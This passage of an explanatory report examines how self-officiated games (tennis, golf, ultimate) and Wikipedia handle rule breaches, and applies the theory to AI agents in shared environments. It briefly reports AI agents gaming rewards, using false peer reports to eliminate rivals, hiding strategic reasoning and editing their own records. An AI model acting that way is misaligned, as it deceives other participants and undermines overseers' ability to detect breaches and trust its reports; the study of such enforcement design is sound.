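# Rule Compliance Among AI Agents Without a Referee

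## What it means to play without a referee

Some games and communities are self-officiated, meaning they have no referee and the participants themselves detect rule breaches, settle disputes and apply the consequences. Much amateur tennis works this way, as do ultimate (a team sport played with a flying disc), most ordinary rounds of golf and, to a large extent, Wikipedia. The arrangement now matters in practice for AI agents too, which are language models that act through tools over many steps toward a goal. Agents that belong to different people increasingly work in places where nobody is in charge of all of them.

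Tennis offers a simple example of the problem. If the ball brushes a player's sleeve during a rally, the player feels it, but the opponent at the far end of the court doesn't see it. Under the code of conduct in the United States Tennis Association's handbook, *2025 Friend at Court* (2025), the player must concede the point, and the opponent "is not entitled to make these calls". Only the player who would lose the point can call the breach, and that player would almost certainly get away with staying silent.

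Line calls create the opposite temptation, because each player calls the balls that land on their own side of the net and wins the point by calling "out". To counter this, the association requires players to give their opponent the benefit of any doubt, whereas an umpire should be impartial. A player may call a ball out only after clearly seeing space between the ball and the line, and may not ask for a replay because they did not see the ball land.

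Honest calls are useful even when there is a referee. Top-level volleyball has officials and video replay to detect touches, but the Asian Volleyball Confederation (2023) announced that players at that year's Nations League finals would receive a green card for admitting that they had touched the net or touched the ball in a block. The team with the most green cards would win $30,000. The organisers wanted to save the time spent on unnecessary video challenges.

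### Three jobs, and who does them

A referee detects breaches, decides what happened when the players disagree, and applies sanctions. A sanction here means any negative consequence of a breach for whoever committed it, from disapproval to expulsion. The rules in question are norms, rules of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow, whether or not anyone has written them down.

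Some rules don't need a referee because agents can't break them. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI agents in simulated markets, follows older research on software agents in distinguishing "regimentation", which means hard constraints on what an agent can do, from enforcement by monitoring and sanctions. If file permissions stop an agent from opening a file, nobody has to watch whether it does. The three jobs are needed only when an agent is able to do something the rules forbid.

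Without a referee, detection depends on two kinds of statement. A self-report is a participant's statement that it has broken a rule, like the tennis player's admission about the sleeve. A peer report is a participant's statement that another participant has broken one. If the accused disputes it, the result is a contested call, which the rules need some way to settle without a judge. The method doesn't have to establish the truth. For example, tennis players who disagree about the score count the points they agree on and replay the others. If that fails and they can't find a score they both accept, they toss a coin.

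In ultimate, the players do all three jobs. The sport's governing body, the World Flying Disc Federation (WFDF, 2025), makes players and captains solely responsible for every call. When they cannot agree on one, the disc goes back to the last undisputed thrower. Sanctions are mild. Teams discipline their own members, captains settle deliberate breaches between themselves, and under the scoring system in WFDF's *Spirit of the Game*, each team rates the other after the match on questions such as whether it was fair-minded.

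Golfers must recognise their own breaches and add the penalty strokes to their own score, according to *The Game, Player Conduct and the Rules*, published by the R&A, one of the sport's rule-making bodies. In stroke play, where everyone in the field competes on total score, they also have a duty to report other players' breaches, which protects the other competitors. Under the R&A's *Resolving Rules Issues During Round; Rulings by Referee and Committee*, a golfer who believes that another has broken a rule and is ignoring it should tell that player, the player's marker or an official. A golfer who keeps quiet risks disqualification if the organising committee judges the silence to be serious misconduct. In match play, one against one, the two opponents may agree how to settle a rules question, and their agreement stands even if it was wrong. In stroke play, players may not settle it between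 themselves, and the committee decides. This difference makes sense because a bad agreement in match play hurts only someone who agreed to it, while in stroke play it could hurt the rest of the field.

Golf therefore keeps a central enforcer in reserve, a single authority that rules on breaches and can punish them. Tennis often does too, since a player who faces a pattern of bad calls may send for an official and refuse to play on until one responds. But a committee cannot see every breach. The R&A tells committees to disregard video of a breach that the naked eye could not have caught, but the breach still counts if the player was aware of it, for instance because they felt the club touch the sand. The ruling then depends on the player's honesty, as the point did in tennis.

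Any Wikipedia editor can undo a bad edit. Under Wikipedia's dispute resolution policy, editors who cannot agree can ask uninvolved editors for their views. Nobody has to take part, but the discussion can reach a consensus without those who stay away. Fewer people can impose sanctions. Administrators, who are volunteer editors appointed by the community, can block other editors, and on the English-language site an arbitration committee of elected editors makes binding decisions on misconduct. The Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind the site, can also ban users, and 21 administrators of the English-language site resigned after it did so in 2019.

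In a team of AI agents, who does the referee's work depends on who built the environment. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that compete for rewards, for example by writing social media posts to win simulated users' votes. The agents detect breaches by reporting each other, and the environment sanctions an agent by removing it, so that it earns nothing for the remaining rounds. In the simplest version, any report removes its target at once. Nobody judges whether the report is true, and a falsely reported agent can't contest it. When designers let agents decide things together, the methods tend to be crude. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing agents with different owners, cites a survey of 52 multi-agent designs in which 68% used either a dictator or simple plurality voting.

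### Honest error, cheating and collusion

The rules of golf distinguish honest error, accidental rule-breaking and cheating more sharply than most rules do. A golfer often has to estimate something, such as the point where a ball crossed into a pond. If the golfer takes reasonable care, the R&A accepts the estimate as an honest error, without penalty, even when video later proves it wrong. Breaking a rule by accident brings a penalty of a stroke or two, meant to cancel any advantage the player could have gained. A player who knows that a penalty applies and deliberately leaves it out is cheating, and is disqualified.

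Collusion is cooperation between participants that benefits them at the expense of the rules or of others. Golfers who agree to ignore a rule they know applies are disqualified as soon as one of them has started the round, even if they have not yet acted on the agreement. The severity is understandable because a lone cheat still has to fear being reported by the other player, and an agreement between the two removes that deterrent too.

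These distinctions are hard to apply to AI agents because the line between error and cheating depends on what the participant knew. For example, it can be hard for an observer to distinguish reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, from a misunderstanding of the task. Researchers can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and Ye and Steinhardt found agents there that planned to use reports to get rid of competitors. They also point out that agents don't always write out their reasoning, so counting such passages understates how much of the behaviour is strategic. An agent that doesn't mention a breach may be hiding something, or may never have noticed the breach.

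### Why there may be no common enforcer

When one organisation deploys every agent in a system, it can act as referee and decide alone what to enforce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this singular governance. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept a common framework that binds them all, roughly as clubs in a league do. In an open environment, no authority governs, and the only constraints common to all agents are those the public infrastructure enforces.

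Self-officiating would matter most in open environments, and agents end up in them without anyone planning it. Different parties build agents on different models and for different purposes, so a group of agents has no natural central point of control, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it. Any restraints come from each agent's own provider and do not bind other providers' agents. Most research has studied other settings. In *AgentCity*'s comparison with earlier work, the well-known simulated societies (one of 25 agents, another of 1,000) each had a single owner who could have stepped in at any time.

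A platform that hosts other people's agents could in principle referee them. Ye and Steinhardt doubt that watching each agent separately will scale in decentralised systems, so they have the agents' peers supervise instead.

### How agents differ from players

Several things that keep a golfer honest have no obvious counterpart in an agent.

Two tennis players each have their own eyes and conscience, but two AI agents may be the same model running under different instructions, with identical weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds). In Ye and Steinhardt's main experiments, the rule-abiding and rule-breaking agents all start from one base model and differ only in some further training or their prompts. A peer report is useful as evidence because the reporter is an independent witness. If the reporter and the accused share a blind spot, a second opinion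 from a copy adds little, and a flaw in one agent may well be a flaw in all of them.

A golfer known for improving a lie in the rough keeps that reputation at the club for years, but an AI agent's memory may be wiped. The simulated agents play fifteen rounds and keep only the latest five in view, so by the end an agent can't remember what it or a rival did at the start. Any reputation has to be kept in an external record that someone else maintains and the other agents can read.

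A human player can decide whether to admit breaking a rule, but an AI agent acts for a principal, the person or firm that set its goal, who may prefer that it stay silent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of deployed agents, summarises three difficulties that Kolt set out in 2025: agents have information that their principals lack, they have wide discretion over open-ended tasks, and the mechanisms of loyalty that traditionally constrain human agents are missing. An agent can break rules because its deployer told it to win at any cost, or because of a side effect of training that the deployer knows nothing about.

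A sanction may not matter to the agent. Disqualification hurts a golfer, and even a cold look from an opponent is unpleasant. In the simulation, a removed agent receives zero reward from then on. Whether that deters it depends on how training and the prompt have shaped the model's response to rewards, and there is no reason to assume that this response resembles a person's response to losing. The sanction may instead fall on the owner, who loses the agent's earnings, but the loss is small if a new copy can start the next morning under another name. Among its safeguards, *Agents of Chaos* lists an identifier that traces each agent to a human principal, which would stop owners from evading sanctions this way.

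Agents also lack much of the background that players bring to a match. The tennis code calls itself a guide to "the unwritten rules of tennis", and most players learn those rules long before they read them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that agents do not follow all the unwritten rules that people do, and may never. Designers therefore have to spell out the behavior they expect from agents.

Rule violations can be easier to check among AI agents than among human players. A ball that brushes a player's sleeve leaves no trace, whereas software can log every action an agent takes, and another model can read the log. But when agents belong to different firms, each firm holds its own logs and has little reason to share them with a competitor who complains.

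### The question, and what could answer it

What leads players to make honest calls when there is no referee, and do the same things work for AI agents? No single kind of evidence answers both questions.

Theory can state the conditions under which a participant benefits from reporting honestly. It usually assumes that participants pursue a fixed set of preferences, and Ye and Steinhardt argue that this assumption fails for language models, whose behaviour shifts with training and prompting. Studies of real sport observe players who know each other and have something at stake, but a researcher on the sideline can count only calls and arguments, not the touches that nobody admitted. Surveys uncover some of these hidden violations, as far as players will admit to them in a questionnaire. In laboratory experiments, the experimenter knows the truth, or at least what honest answers would look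 like on average, but the sums are small and the participants are strangers who will not meet again. Online communities leave nearly complete records of who accused whom and what followed. Because their members chose to join and can leave, it is hard to say whether the rules produced the good behaviour or attracted people who would have behaved well anyway.

In a simulation, researchers can set almost everything, including how many of the AI agents are dishonest. This control is the method's strength and also its main limit. Half of Ye and Steinhardt's agents are bad by design, so their results can help show which enforcement schemes hold up under attack, but not how common bad agents are. Another language model decides what counts as a violation. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89% of agents, depending on the environment, and mostly erred by missing violations, so even the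 ground truth in such a study is an estimate. Training studies can show that a model learns to report its own breaches on the tests its developers thought of, but they don't establish what it does elsewhere. Incidents outside planned experiments have the realism that simulations lack. They prove that something can happen, but we can't tell how often, since nobody has counted the times agents had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

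## Theory of when honest reporting pays

Suppose a participant has broken a rule and has to decide whether to say so. Owning up brings a penalty r. Staying silent brings a larger penalty F if somebody finds out, which happens with probability p. Silence also carries a lying cost c, which is whatever the participant loses by lying even if nobody ever finds out. For a person, that might be guilt. A participant who compares the two totals and picks the smaller one will report the breach if

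r ≤ pF + c

If F is 100, p is 0.2 and there is no lying cost, the participant will accept a penalty of up to 20 for owning up. If p falls to 0.02, the limit drops to 2. Adding a lying cost of 5 raises it to 7, most of which comes from the lying cost.

For the tennis player whose sleeve brushed the ball, p is close to zero and r is a whole point, so honest reporting depends almost entirely on c. F matters more in golf, because a player who knowingly leaves out a penalty faces disqualification. If a golfer thinks disqualification is as bad as losing 50 strokes, reporting a two-stroke penalty is worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 4%, even for a golfer with no conscience.

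### How large the discount for owning up should be

Lowering r makes the inequality easier to satisfy, but a very low r also weakens deterrence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how an authority can get the reports without weakening deterrence. In its model, which leaves out the lying cost, the authority sets the reduced penalty equal to the penalty a silent violator should expect, so r = pF. Violators then expect the same penalty whether or not they report, so the same people break the rule as before. But they now report it (the model assumes that people who are indifferent tell the truth), and the authority doesn't need to examine anyone who has confessed.

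For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 people break a rule, and an authority examines a random fifth of the 1,000. Without self-reporting, it examines 200 people. If it offers a penalty of 20 instead of 100 for confessing, the 100 violators confess and it examines a fifth of the other 900, which is 180. The saving is larger when the authority already knows about a breach and is looking for the culprit, since one confession ends the search. There may be no saving when enforcement means posting an officer at the roadside, because the officer has to be there whether or not anyone confesses.

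Violators might also confess to a lesser breach than the one they committed. To prevent this, Kaplow and Shavell propose checking people less often the more serious the breach they confess to. Say the maximum penalty is 100, and the penalty after confessing is 20 for the worst breach and 5 for a minor one. The authority should then check 20% of those who report nothing, about 16% of those who report the minor breach and nobody who confesses to the worst. A serious violator who admits only the minor breach gets a penalty of 5 and a 16% chance of another 95. The expected total is about 20, the same as the penalty for confessing fully.

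The basic model assumes that examinations always reveal the truth and that collecting fines costs nothing. If examinations can be wrong, the numbers change but self-reporting keeps its advantage. For example, if examiners wrongly clear a quarter of the guilty people they examine, the reduced penalty has to fall from 20 to 15. If they also convict some innocent people, everyone the authority punishes for concealment is innocent, because all the guilty have already confessed. The cost of processing reports can do more to weaken the case for self-reporting. The authority has to process every confession, whereas it would never have dealt with most silent violators, so for trivial breaches the scheme may cost more than it saves.

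Real violators often stay silent, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons. The discount for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the risk of being caught, or not know that they have broken a rule. Some also know that their own chance of detection is well below average, so a discount based on the average won't persuade them. This applies to a golfer alone in the trees and to an AI agent that knows which of its actions nobody logs.

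The model is harder to apply to AI agents for two further reasons. First, the penalty F has to reach the agent, or somebody who controls it, before the agent disappears. Second, the maximum penalty in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. An agent removed after the fourteenth of fifteen rounds loses only one round's earnings.

The other difficulty is that an agent may not weigh consequences at all. It may confess when silence would serve it better, because its training rewarded candour, or hide a breach when confessing would do it little harm. Experimenters can measure how averse people are to lying, but in a language model the nearest equivalent to c is a tendency that a different prompt might remove. A designer could therefore get p and F exactly right and still mispredict the agent's behaviour. The inequality is probably still useful for the people who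 run the agents. If self-reports cost a firm money and the firm keeps whichever agents earn the most, it will gradually end up with agents that don't report, even if no agent ever did the calculation.

### When the same players meet again

Kaplow and Shavell's scheme needs a central enforcer to run the checks and collect F. Players without a referee must impose the penalty themselves, most simply by treating a known liar worse in later rounds.

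Suppose an honest call costs a player d now. If the player lies instead, the others recognise the lie with probability q, and from then on the liar loses v in every round, perhaps because nobody gives them the benefit of the doubt any more. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the player gives to the next round compared with this one. The round after that gets weight δ², and so on, and the weights of all future rounds add up to δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if

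d ≤ qv · δ/(1 − δ)

With d = 3, v = 1 and q = 0.5, the sum of the weights must be at least 6, so δ must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, the player must expect at least six more rounds. If the others recognise only one lie in ten, rather than one in two, the player must expect at least 30.

For AI agents, δ has to include the chance that the agent will still be the same recognisable participant next round. An agent that gives the next round a weight of 0.95 but has a 10% chance of returning under a new name has an effective δ of 0.855, which is just too low in this example. Short memories have a similar effect. Ye and Steinhardt's agents see only the latest five rounds, so if they punish a lie only while they can still see it, the expected punishment is at most 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and lying is the better strategy however patient the liar is.

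A known final round also weakens the incentive to be honest, because nobody can punish a lie told in it. In a fifteen-round game with the same numbers, perfect memory and no discounting, honesty is in a player's interest only up to the ninth round. If the players foresee lying after that, they may have no reason to be honest earlier either.

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory, describes a 2001 result by Friedman and Resnick about communities whose members can leave and rejoin under another name. No punishment can make such a member worse off than a newcomer, but the community can still deter cheating by treating newcomers badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. In the example above, a liar gains 3 from the lie and has an even chance of having to start again, so the dues would have to take at least 6 from a newcomer. Honest newcomers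 bear the same loss. For agents, a deposit that the owner forfeits after a breach could serve the same purpose, if someone can hold the money.

### Enforcement among strangers

In a large group, the person who suffers from a lie may never meet the liar again, so someone else has to punish the liar. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied this problem for players who keep changing partners. The standard setting is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An honest call that loses the caller a point has much the same structure.

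Kandori found that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know nothing beyond their own experience. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defector defects from then on. Their later partners do the same, and defection spreads until it reaches the person who started it. Sufficiently patient players therefore don't defect first. They don't need to recognise each other or keep records. The group can be large, because defection spreads exponentially at first. According to Wolitzky, the time it takes to spread grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so it would take roughly twice as long in a group of a million as in a group of a thousand.

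This punishment falls on everybody, and one honest error can set it off. In 1994 Ellison showed that players can cope with rare errors by restarting cooperation from time to time. But Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is impossible if anonymous players might be the kind who never cooperate. Wolitzky's survey gives a version for large groups in which each player has a small, independent chance of being a permanent defector. One more defector hardly changes what anyone in such a group sees, so a player who could cooperate does about as well by always defecting. Nearly everyone therefore defects, however patient they are.

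Recognising partners solves the problem if the same pairs meet often, because each pair can police itself. But if particular partners rarely meet again, cooperation still fails, according to a companion paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2020). In each meeting, a player learns one thing about one other player, so learning about everyone takes about as many meetings as the group has members, and by then any punishment is too distant to deter anyone.

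Letting partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they act restores cooperation, because each conversation then carries information about the whole group. Peer reports may therefore be necessary in large groups with some bad members. The proof shows that a stable pattern of useful gossip exists, but not that a real group would settle into it or that members with a grudge would tell the truth. Still, the theory suggests that cooperation is unlikely in a group of AI agents with as many bad members as Ye and Steinhardt's unless the agents can share what they have seen.

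*Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2020) shows that patient anonymous players can sustain cooperation if they announce a name before each transaction, even when nobody can check it. This is encouraging for agents that cannot prove who they are, but the result again depends on patience, and an agent created for one task may have no reason to be patient.

### Records that their subjects can edit

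In Kandori's other main result, players have more information and can achieve more with it. Each player carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, which changes according to a known rule when the player behaves well or badly. A stranger needs to see only the label. Patient players can then sustain any outcome that benefits them all, and they can punish the guilty without also punishing the innocent, as long as the guilty can eventually regain good standing. Reputation scores for AI agents apply the same idea, letting an agent with no memory of its own face the consequences of its earlier behaviour, as long as the score stays attached to it.

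The label also has to be accurate, and an agent can edit a record made of its own reports. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) examines what happens when players can delete entries about themselves before they meet their next partner. Players who expect to live long enough almost never cooperate. A player who deletes the latest bad entry can show the next partner the same record as before, so the record never loses value. The only reason left to cooperate is to improve the record, and it can improve only so much. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile in a limited number of rounds, which are a tiny part of a very long life.

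A longer future always made honesty easier in the simple repeated game, but it can destroy honesty when players can edit their records. Pei finds that players with middling lifespans can still sustain some cooperation in certain games. If the record is also prone to error, adding favourable entries does similar damage to deleting bad ones. These results are a strong argument for using logs that neither the AI agent nor its owner can alter, and for treating self-reports as an addition to those logs. The argument assumes that agents take every chance to edit their records in their own favour. An agent that leaves its record alone out of habit would do better than Pei's players, at least until its owner noticed that the record could be edited.

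### Punishing those who don't punish

All of these arrangements need someone to impose the sanction, but punishing people is usually unpleasant or expensive, so people would rather leave it to somebody else. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a metanorm, which says that members should punish those who fail to punish. Golf's rule against keeping quiet about another player's breach is an example.

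Axelrod tested the idea in a computer simulation with 20 simple agents. An agent that broke the rule gained 3 points, and each of the others lost 1. Any agent that saw the breach could punish it, in which case the punisher lost 2 points and the violator lost 9. Each agent had a level of boldness, which set how much risk of being seen it would take, and a level of vengefulness, its probability of punishing a breach. The most successful agents had more offspring. With punishment alone, the norm tended to collapse, because vengeful agents bore the losses from punishing while everyone shared the benefit. Axelrod then let agents also punish those who had seen a breach and let it pass, with the same losses for punisher and punished, and the norm took hold in all five runs.

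Each of Axelrod's runs lasted only 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the simulation and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Their results matched Axelrod's after 100 generations, but in the long run the norm usually collapsed. Once agents have become timid, they break the rule only when hardly anyone is likely to see, so an agent that sees a breach and ignores it is also unlikely to be noticed. Vengefulness then no longer benefits agents, so it declines and boldness returns. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from breaking the rule from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because more frequent breaches gave agents more chances to catch those who failed to punish.

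The result also depended on unusual payoffs. An agent could gain 3 from a breach in a round but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut this second penalty, and the loss to the agent imposing it, to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. People do tend to complain far less about a colleague who tolerates lateness than about the colleague who is late. A later replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod but differed from Galan and Izquierdo on whether the willingness to punish violators has to be tied to the willingness to punish bystanders. Metanorms can probably protect a norm for a while, but these simulations are weak evidence that they can do so indefinitely.

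Language models don't breed, but owners who copy the most profitable agents and retire the rest create similar selection. An agent that returns under a new name, with no history, also can't be held to account for the breaches it ignored under its old one. But a developer can train or instruct agents to report what they see, whether or not they benefit, and then selection is the main threat to that habit. The decline that Galan and Izquierdo describe suggests testing agents' willingness to report with staged breaches, since real ones may become too rare to reveal that it has faded.

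In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the economist and political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations with communities that had failed to. She drew eight design principles from the successful cases. They include clear boundaries on who belongs, a say for most members in changing the rules, cheap ways to settle disputes, and monitors who are members or answer to the members. Another is graduated sanctions, under which a first offence brings a small penalty and repeated or more serious offences bring larger ones.

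This looks like the opposite of Kaplow and Shavell's advice, which is to make the penalty for concealment as high as possible so that the authority can check less. Their advice works if checks are accurate. Without a referee, mistakes are common, and harsh penalties quickly drive out honest members. A member who accidentally breaks a rule in 2% of rounds will last 50 rounds on average if expelled for the first offence, and 150 if expelled for the third. Permanent exclusion can also discourage reporting. As Pei notes, Ali and Miller found in 2016 that when players choose what to disclose about their previous partners, communities that forgive can sustain more cooperation than those that ostracise offenders permanently.

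But under the reporting inequality, mild penalties can weaken the incentive to self-report. If the first concealed breach brings a penalty of only 10 and p is 0.2, a violator with no aversion to lying will report it only if the penalty for admitting it is at most 2. A community that wants both forgiveness and self-reports has to keep the penalty for an admitted breach below the penalty for a hidden one.

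Ostrom's communities also had advantages that groups of agents often lack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* cites her work among the evidence that the threat of exclusion is powerful in small groups whose members can observe each other accurately. Graduated sanctions depend on lasting identities, because an agent that returns under a new name will be treated as a first offender each time.

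### Paying for reports that predict other reports

A witness to someone else's breach may gain nothing by describing it truthfully, and often nobody can check the report. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction, which pays witnesses according to how well their reports predict another witness's report. This method needs no verifier (a person, program or model that checks whether a reported breach took place).

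Rewarding witnesses only for agreeing would not make them report honestly. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a quarter of its tasks, and each of two witnesses has a 40% chance of noticing a breach and never sees one that didn't happen. A witness who notices a breach knows that the other has probably missed it, so saying nothing is more likely to match the other's report.

Peer prediction instead treats each witness's report as a forecast of whether the other witness will report a breach. A witness who noticed a breach should expect the other to report it with probability 40%. A witness who noticed nothing should still put the chance of a breach at one in six, and so the chance that the other will report one at about 6.7%. The system works out these forecasts from the reports and pays each witness with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by stating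 their true beliefs. One such formula pays 100 × (1 − e²), where e is the gap between the forecast and what happens, counting a report by the other witness as 1 and silence as 0.

| Payment to a witness who… | if the other reports a breach | if the other reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| reports a breach | 64 | 84 |
| reports nothing | 12.9 | 99.6 |

If the other witness is honest, a witness who noticed the breach expects 0.4 × 64 + 0.6 × 84 = 76 for reporting it and about 65 for keeping quiet. A witness who noticed nothing expects about 94 for saying so and 83 for making a false report, so honesty pays more in both cases. Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Scaling up the payments can also make it worthwhile for a witness to pay attention.

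The table also shows the weakness of the method. If both witnesses always report nothing, each earns 99.6 every time, whereas honest witnesses can expect only 76 if they noticed a breach and about 94 if they didn't. A witness who reports a breach when the other always reports nothing gets 84, so always reporting nothing is an equilibrium. Always reporting a breach is another, though witnesses earn less in it. Schemes that score people only against each other's reports generally have this problem, as a commenter on The Noisy Channel's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) pointed out. If everyone expects the others to give the same untrue answer, everyone does better by giving it too.

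Peer prediction suits short-lived agents better than the other mechanisms because it pays for each report straight away and doesn't require a record of each agent. It needs payments that influence the agents, and an agent that doesn't respond to payment may be honest or dishonest whatever the table shows. It also requires knowing how often breaches happen and how often witnesses notice them, and these rates could change whenever someone deploys a new model.

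The assumption of independent witnesses is harder to meet. Copies of one model share blind spots, and because they reason alike, they may also settle on the same uninformative answer without communicating. An owner who controls both witnesses can also instruct them to stay silent.

Occasional checks can end this kind of silence. In the example, a witness who noticed a breach loses about 15.6 by reporting it if the other witness stays silent. If a verifier could tell from the logs that a witness had noticed, and fined it 100 for not reporting, the verifier would have to catch about 16% of such silences to make reporting worthwhile. This expected fine is the same pF term as in the violator's own decision, so even a scheme designed to work without a verifier may need one some of the time.

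## Field studies of ultimate and pickup basketball

Most games of ultimate have no referee, so the players have to settle every call themselves and still finish the game. Two teams of seven each try to score by catching a pass in the end zone they are attacking. The player holding the disc cannot run with it, and a pass that nobody catches gives the disc to the other team. A typical dispute is over whether an opponent's contact caused an incomplete pass.

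### A foul, step by step

Suppose a defender trips a receiver who is chasing a long pass, and the disc lands out of reach. If nobody calls a foul, the defender's team gets the disc. Under the current rules of WFDF, the sport's governing body, only the receiver can call this foul, and must do so as soon as they recognise it. The trip is a foul even if it was accidental. A foul call doesn't stop play while the disc is in the air, so a catch by the receiver would still have counted. Here the pass was incomplete, so play stops.

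The two players then discuss what happened. Each should briefly explain their side and listen to the other's. Players who had a good view can join in, but people off the field, apart from the captains, should stay out unless a player asks for their input. In its official annotations to the rules, WFDF (2026) expects players to be able to say what they observed, such as a foot lifting before the disc left the thrower's hand. They should be reasonably certain of what they observed, but don't have to be certain that it was a breach. They can also look at video, as long as this doesn't hold up the game unreasonably.

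What happens next depends on how the discussion ends:

| What the players decide | Who gets the disc |
|---|---|
| The defender accepts the foul | The receiver, at the place where the foul happened |
| The defender contests the foul and they cannot agree | The thrower, who throws again |
| They agree that the receiver could not have caught the pass anyway | The defender's team |
| The receiver withdraws the call | The defender's team |

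If the disc goes back to the thrower, all the players return to where they were when the thrower released it. Nobody has to prove anything for this to happen. At championships it also happens quickly, because a call that the players haven't resolved after 45 seconds counts as contested. American rules have no such limit, according to WFDF's (2026) comparison of the two rulebooks.

### Replaying instead of punishing

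Ultimate is played on the assumption that players don't break the rules on purpose. Ordinary breaches therefore carry no harsh penalty, and the remedy is meant to recreate what would probably have happened without the breach. If a defender trips a receiver who would have caught the disc, the receiver gets the disc and the defender's team faces no further penalty.

The replay rule keeps the penalty for admitting a foul, r in the reporting inequality, fairly low. If the attacking team would score 70% of the time from where the foul happened and 50% of the time from where the thrower stood, a defender who accepts the foul instead of contesting it gives up an extra 0.2 goals on average, ignoring what happens after a turnover. If every accepted foul counted as an automatic goal, the defender would give up an extra 0.5.

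If a receiver catches the disc in the end zone and a defender then knocks it out of their hands, however, accepting the foul awards a goal, while contesting it sends the disc back to the thrower. The defender then has the full 0.5 at stake, so defenders lose the most by admitting a foul when a goal depends on it.

The rule also limits false denials much better than false calls. Suppose a receiver misses the disc without being touched and calls a foul. An honest defender contests the call, and the disc goes back to the thrower. The attacking team now has a 50% chance of scoring instead of a lost disc, which is a bigger gain than the 0.2 goals a defender can save by lying. A receiver who realises that the call was an honest mistake has to give up the same 50% chance to withdraw it. WFDF's *Game Advisor Manual v9* (2026), a handbook for the officials who assist players at major events, acknowledges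 that the rules favour the attacking team and that this may not always be the fairest outcome.

For deliberate breaches, the two captains can agree on a stronger remedy that the rules don't provide for, such as awarding a goal to a receiver fouled dangerously in the end zone. The WFDF annotations treat it as cheating to knowingly commit a breach or to knowingly call one that didn't happen. They list behaviour that suggests intent, such as a team continuing to break a rule after somebody has explained it, or calling more and more trivial breaches as the game goes on even though such breaches are no more frequent.

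Players should also tell their opponents about their own uncalled breaches, but they may not stop play to do so. Since in most cases only an opponent can make the call, an admission informs the opponent but brings no automatic remedy. Ultimate therefore depends less on self-reports than tennis does, and honesty matters most when a player responds to an opponent's call.

Replays are possible because players can go back to where they were standing. Designers of AI agents could allow something similar in a software environment that saves its state, so an agent would lose little by admitting a mistake. They can't restore the earlier state once the agent has sent an email or a payment.

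### Team-mates, captains and stoppages

A player who thinks a teammate has made a wrong call or committed a foul should tell that teammate. At championships, captains and coaches can also walk onto the field uninvited during a stoppage and urge one of their own players to change a call, but only if the change would hurt their own team.

This restriction is clever because a coach who says their own player was wrong gives something up by saying it, so the opponents have good reason to believe it. Backing the player would tell the opponents nothing, since a dishonest coach would do the same. According to WFDF's handbook, players who no longer trust all their opponents only need to trust the opposing captain to overrule the ones who make bad calls. The handbook also advises officials that a team-mate who offers to support their own player's call is unlikely to help settle it.

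A player who corrects a team-mate at a tense moment has to put up with the team-mate's annoyance, and the team may lose a goal. A player who saw the foul clearly can instead stay silent without anyone knowing, which is a milder form of the problem of who punishes those who fail to punish rule-breakers.

When discussing individual calls no longer works, either team can call a spirit stoppage, named after the "Spirit of the Game", the sport's term for fair play. Common reasons include increasingly rough play and calls for small breaches that players had previously let go. A team can only call a stoppage when play has already stopped or before the throw that starts a point. Officials stop the clock and all the players from both teams gather in one circle. The captains and spirit captains (players whom each team chooses to deal with questions of fair play) meet separately and agree on how their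 teams will behave from then on. The spirit captains report back to the circle, and everyone returns to their positions. American teams must have tried discussing the problem with their opponents before calling a stoppage, but the international rules don't require this, so teams playing under them can act before relations break down.

The stoppage deals with patterns of doubtful calls, which the call-by-call procedure can't handle. Ten such calls may each be defensible when players discuss them one at a time, and suspicious only when taken together. But the stoppage produces promises without determining who was at fault, and a team could presumably misuse it to rest or to break the opponents' momentum.

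### What opponents' ratings can show

After the game, each team rates the other from 0 to 4 on each of five questions about knowledge of the rules, body contact, fair-mindedness, attitude and communication. A 2 means "good", so a team that behaves normally gets 10 out of 20. The team with the highest ratings at a tournament wins a prize.

Amoroso, Coelho, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing ethical behavior and self-control in elite ultimate championships*, analysed these ratings from five international events in 2022, covering 2,832 games and 7,025 players. The events ranged from under-17 championships to a club championship for older players, with divisions for people over 50. The average score was 10.8 (standard deviation 1.9). The older players' event had the highest average, 11.3, while the other four averaged between 10.3 and 10.5. Teams scored highest on attitude and self-control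 and lowest on knowledge of the rules, which may partly reflect language barriers.

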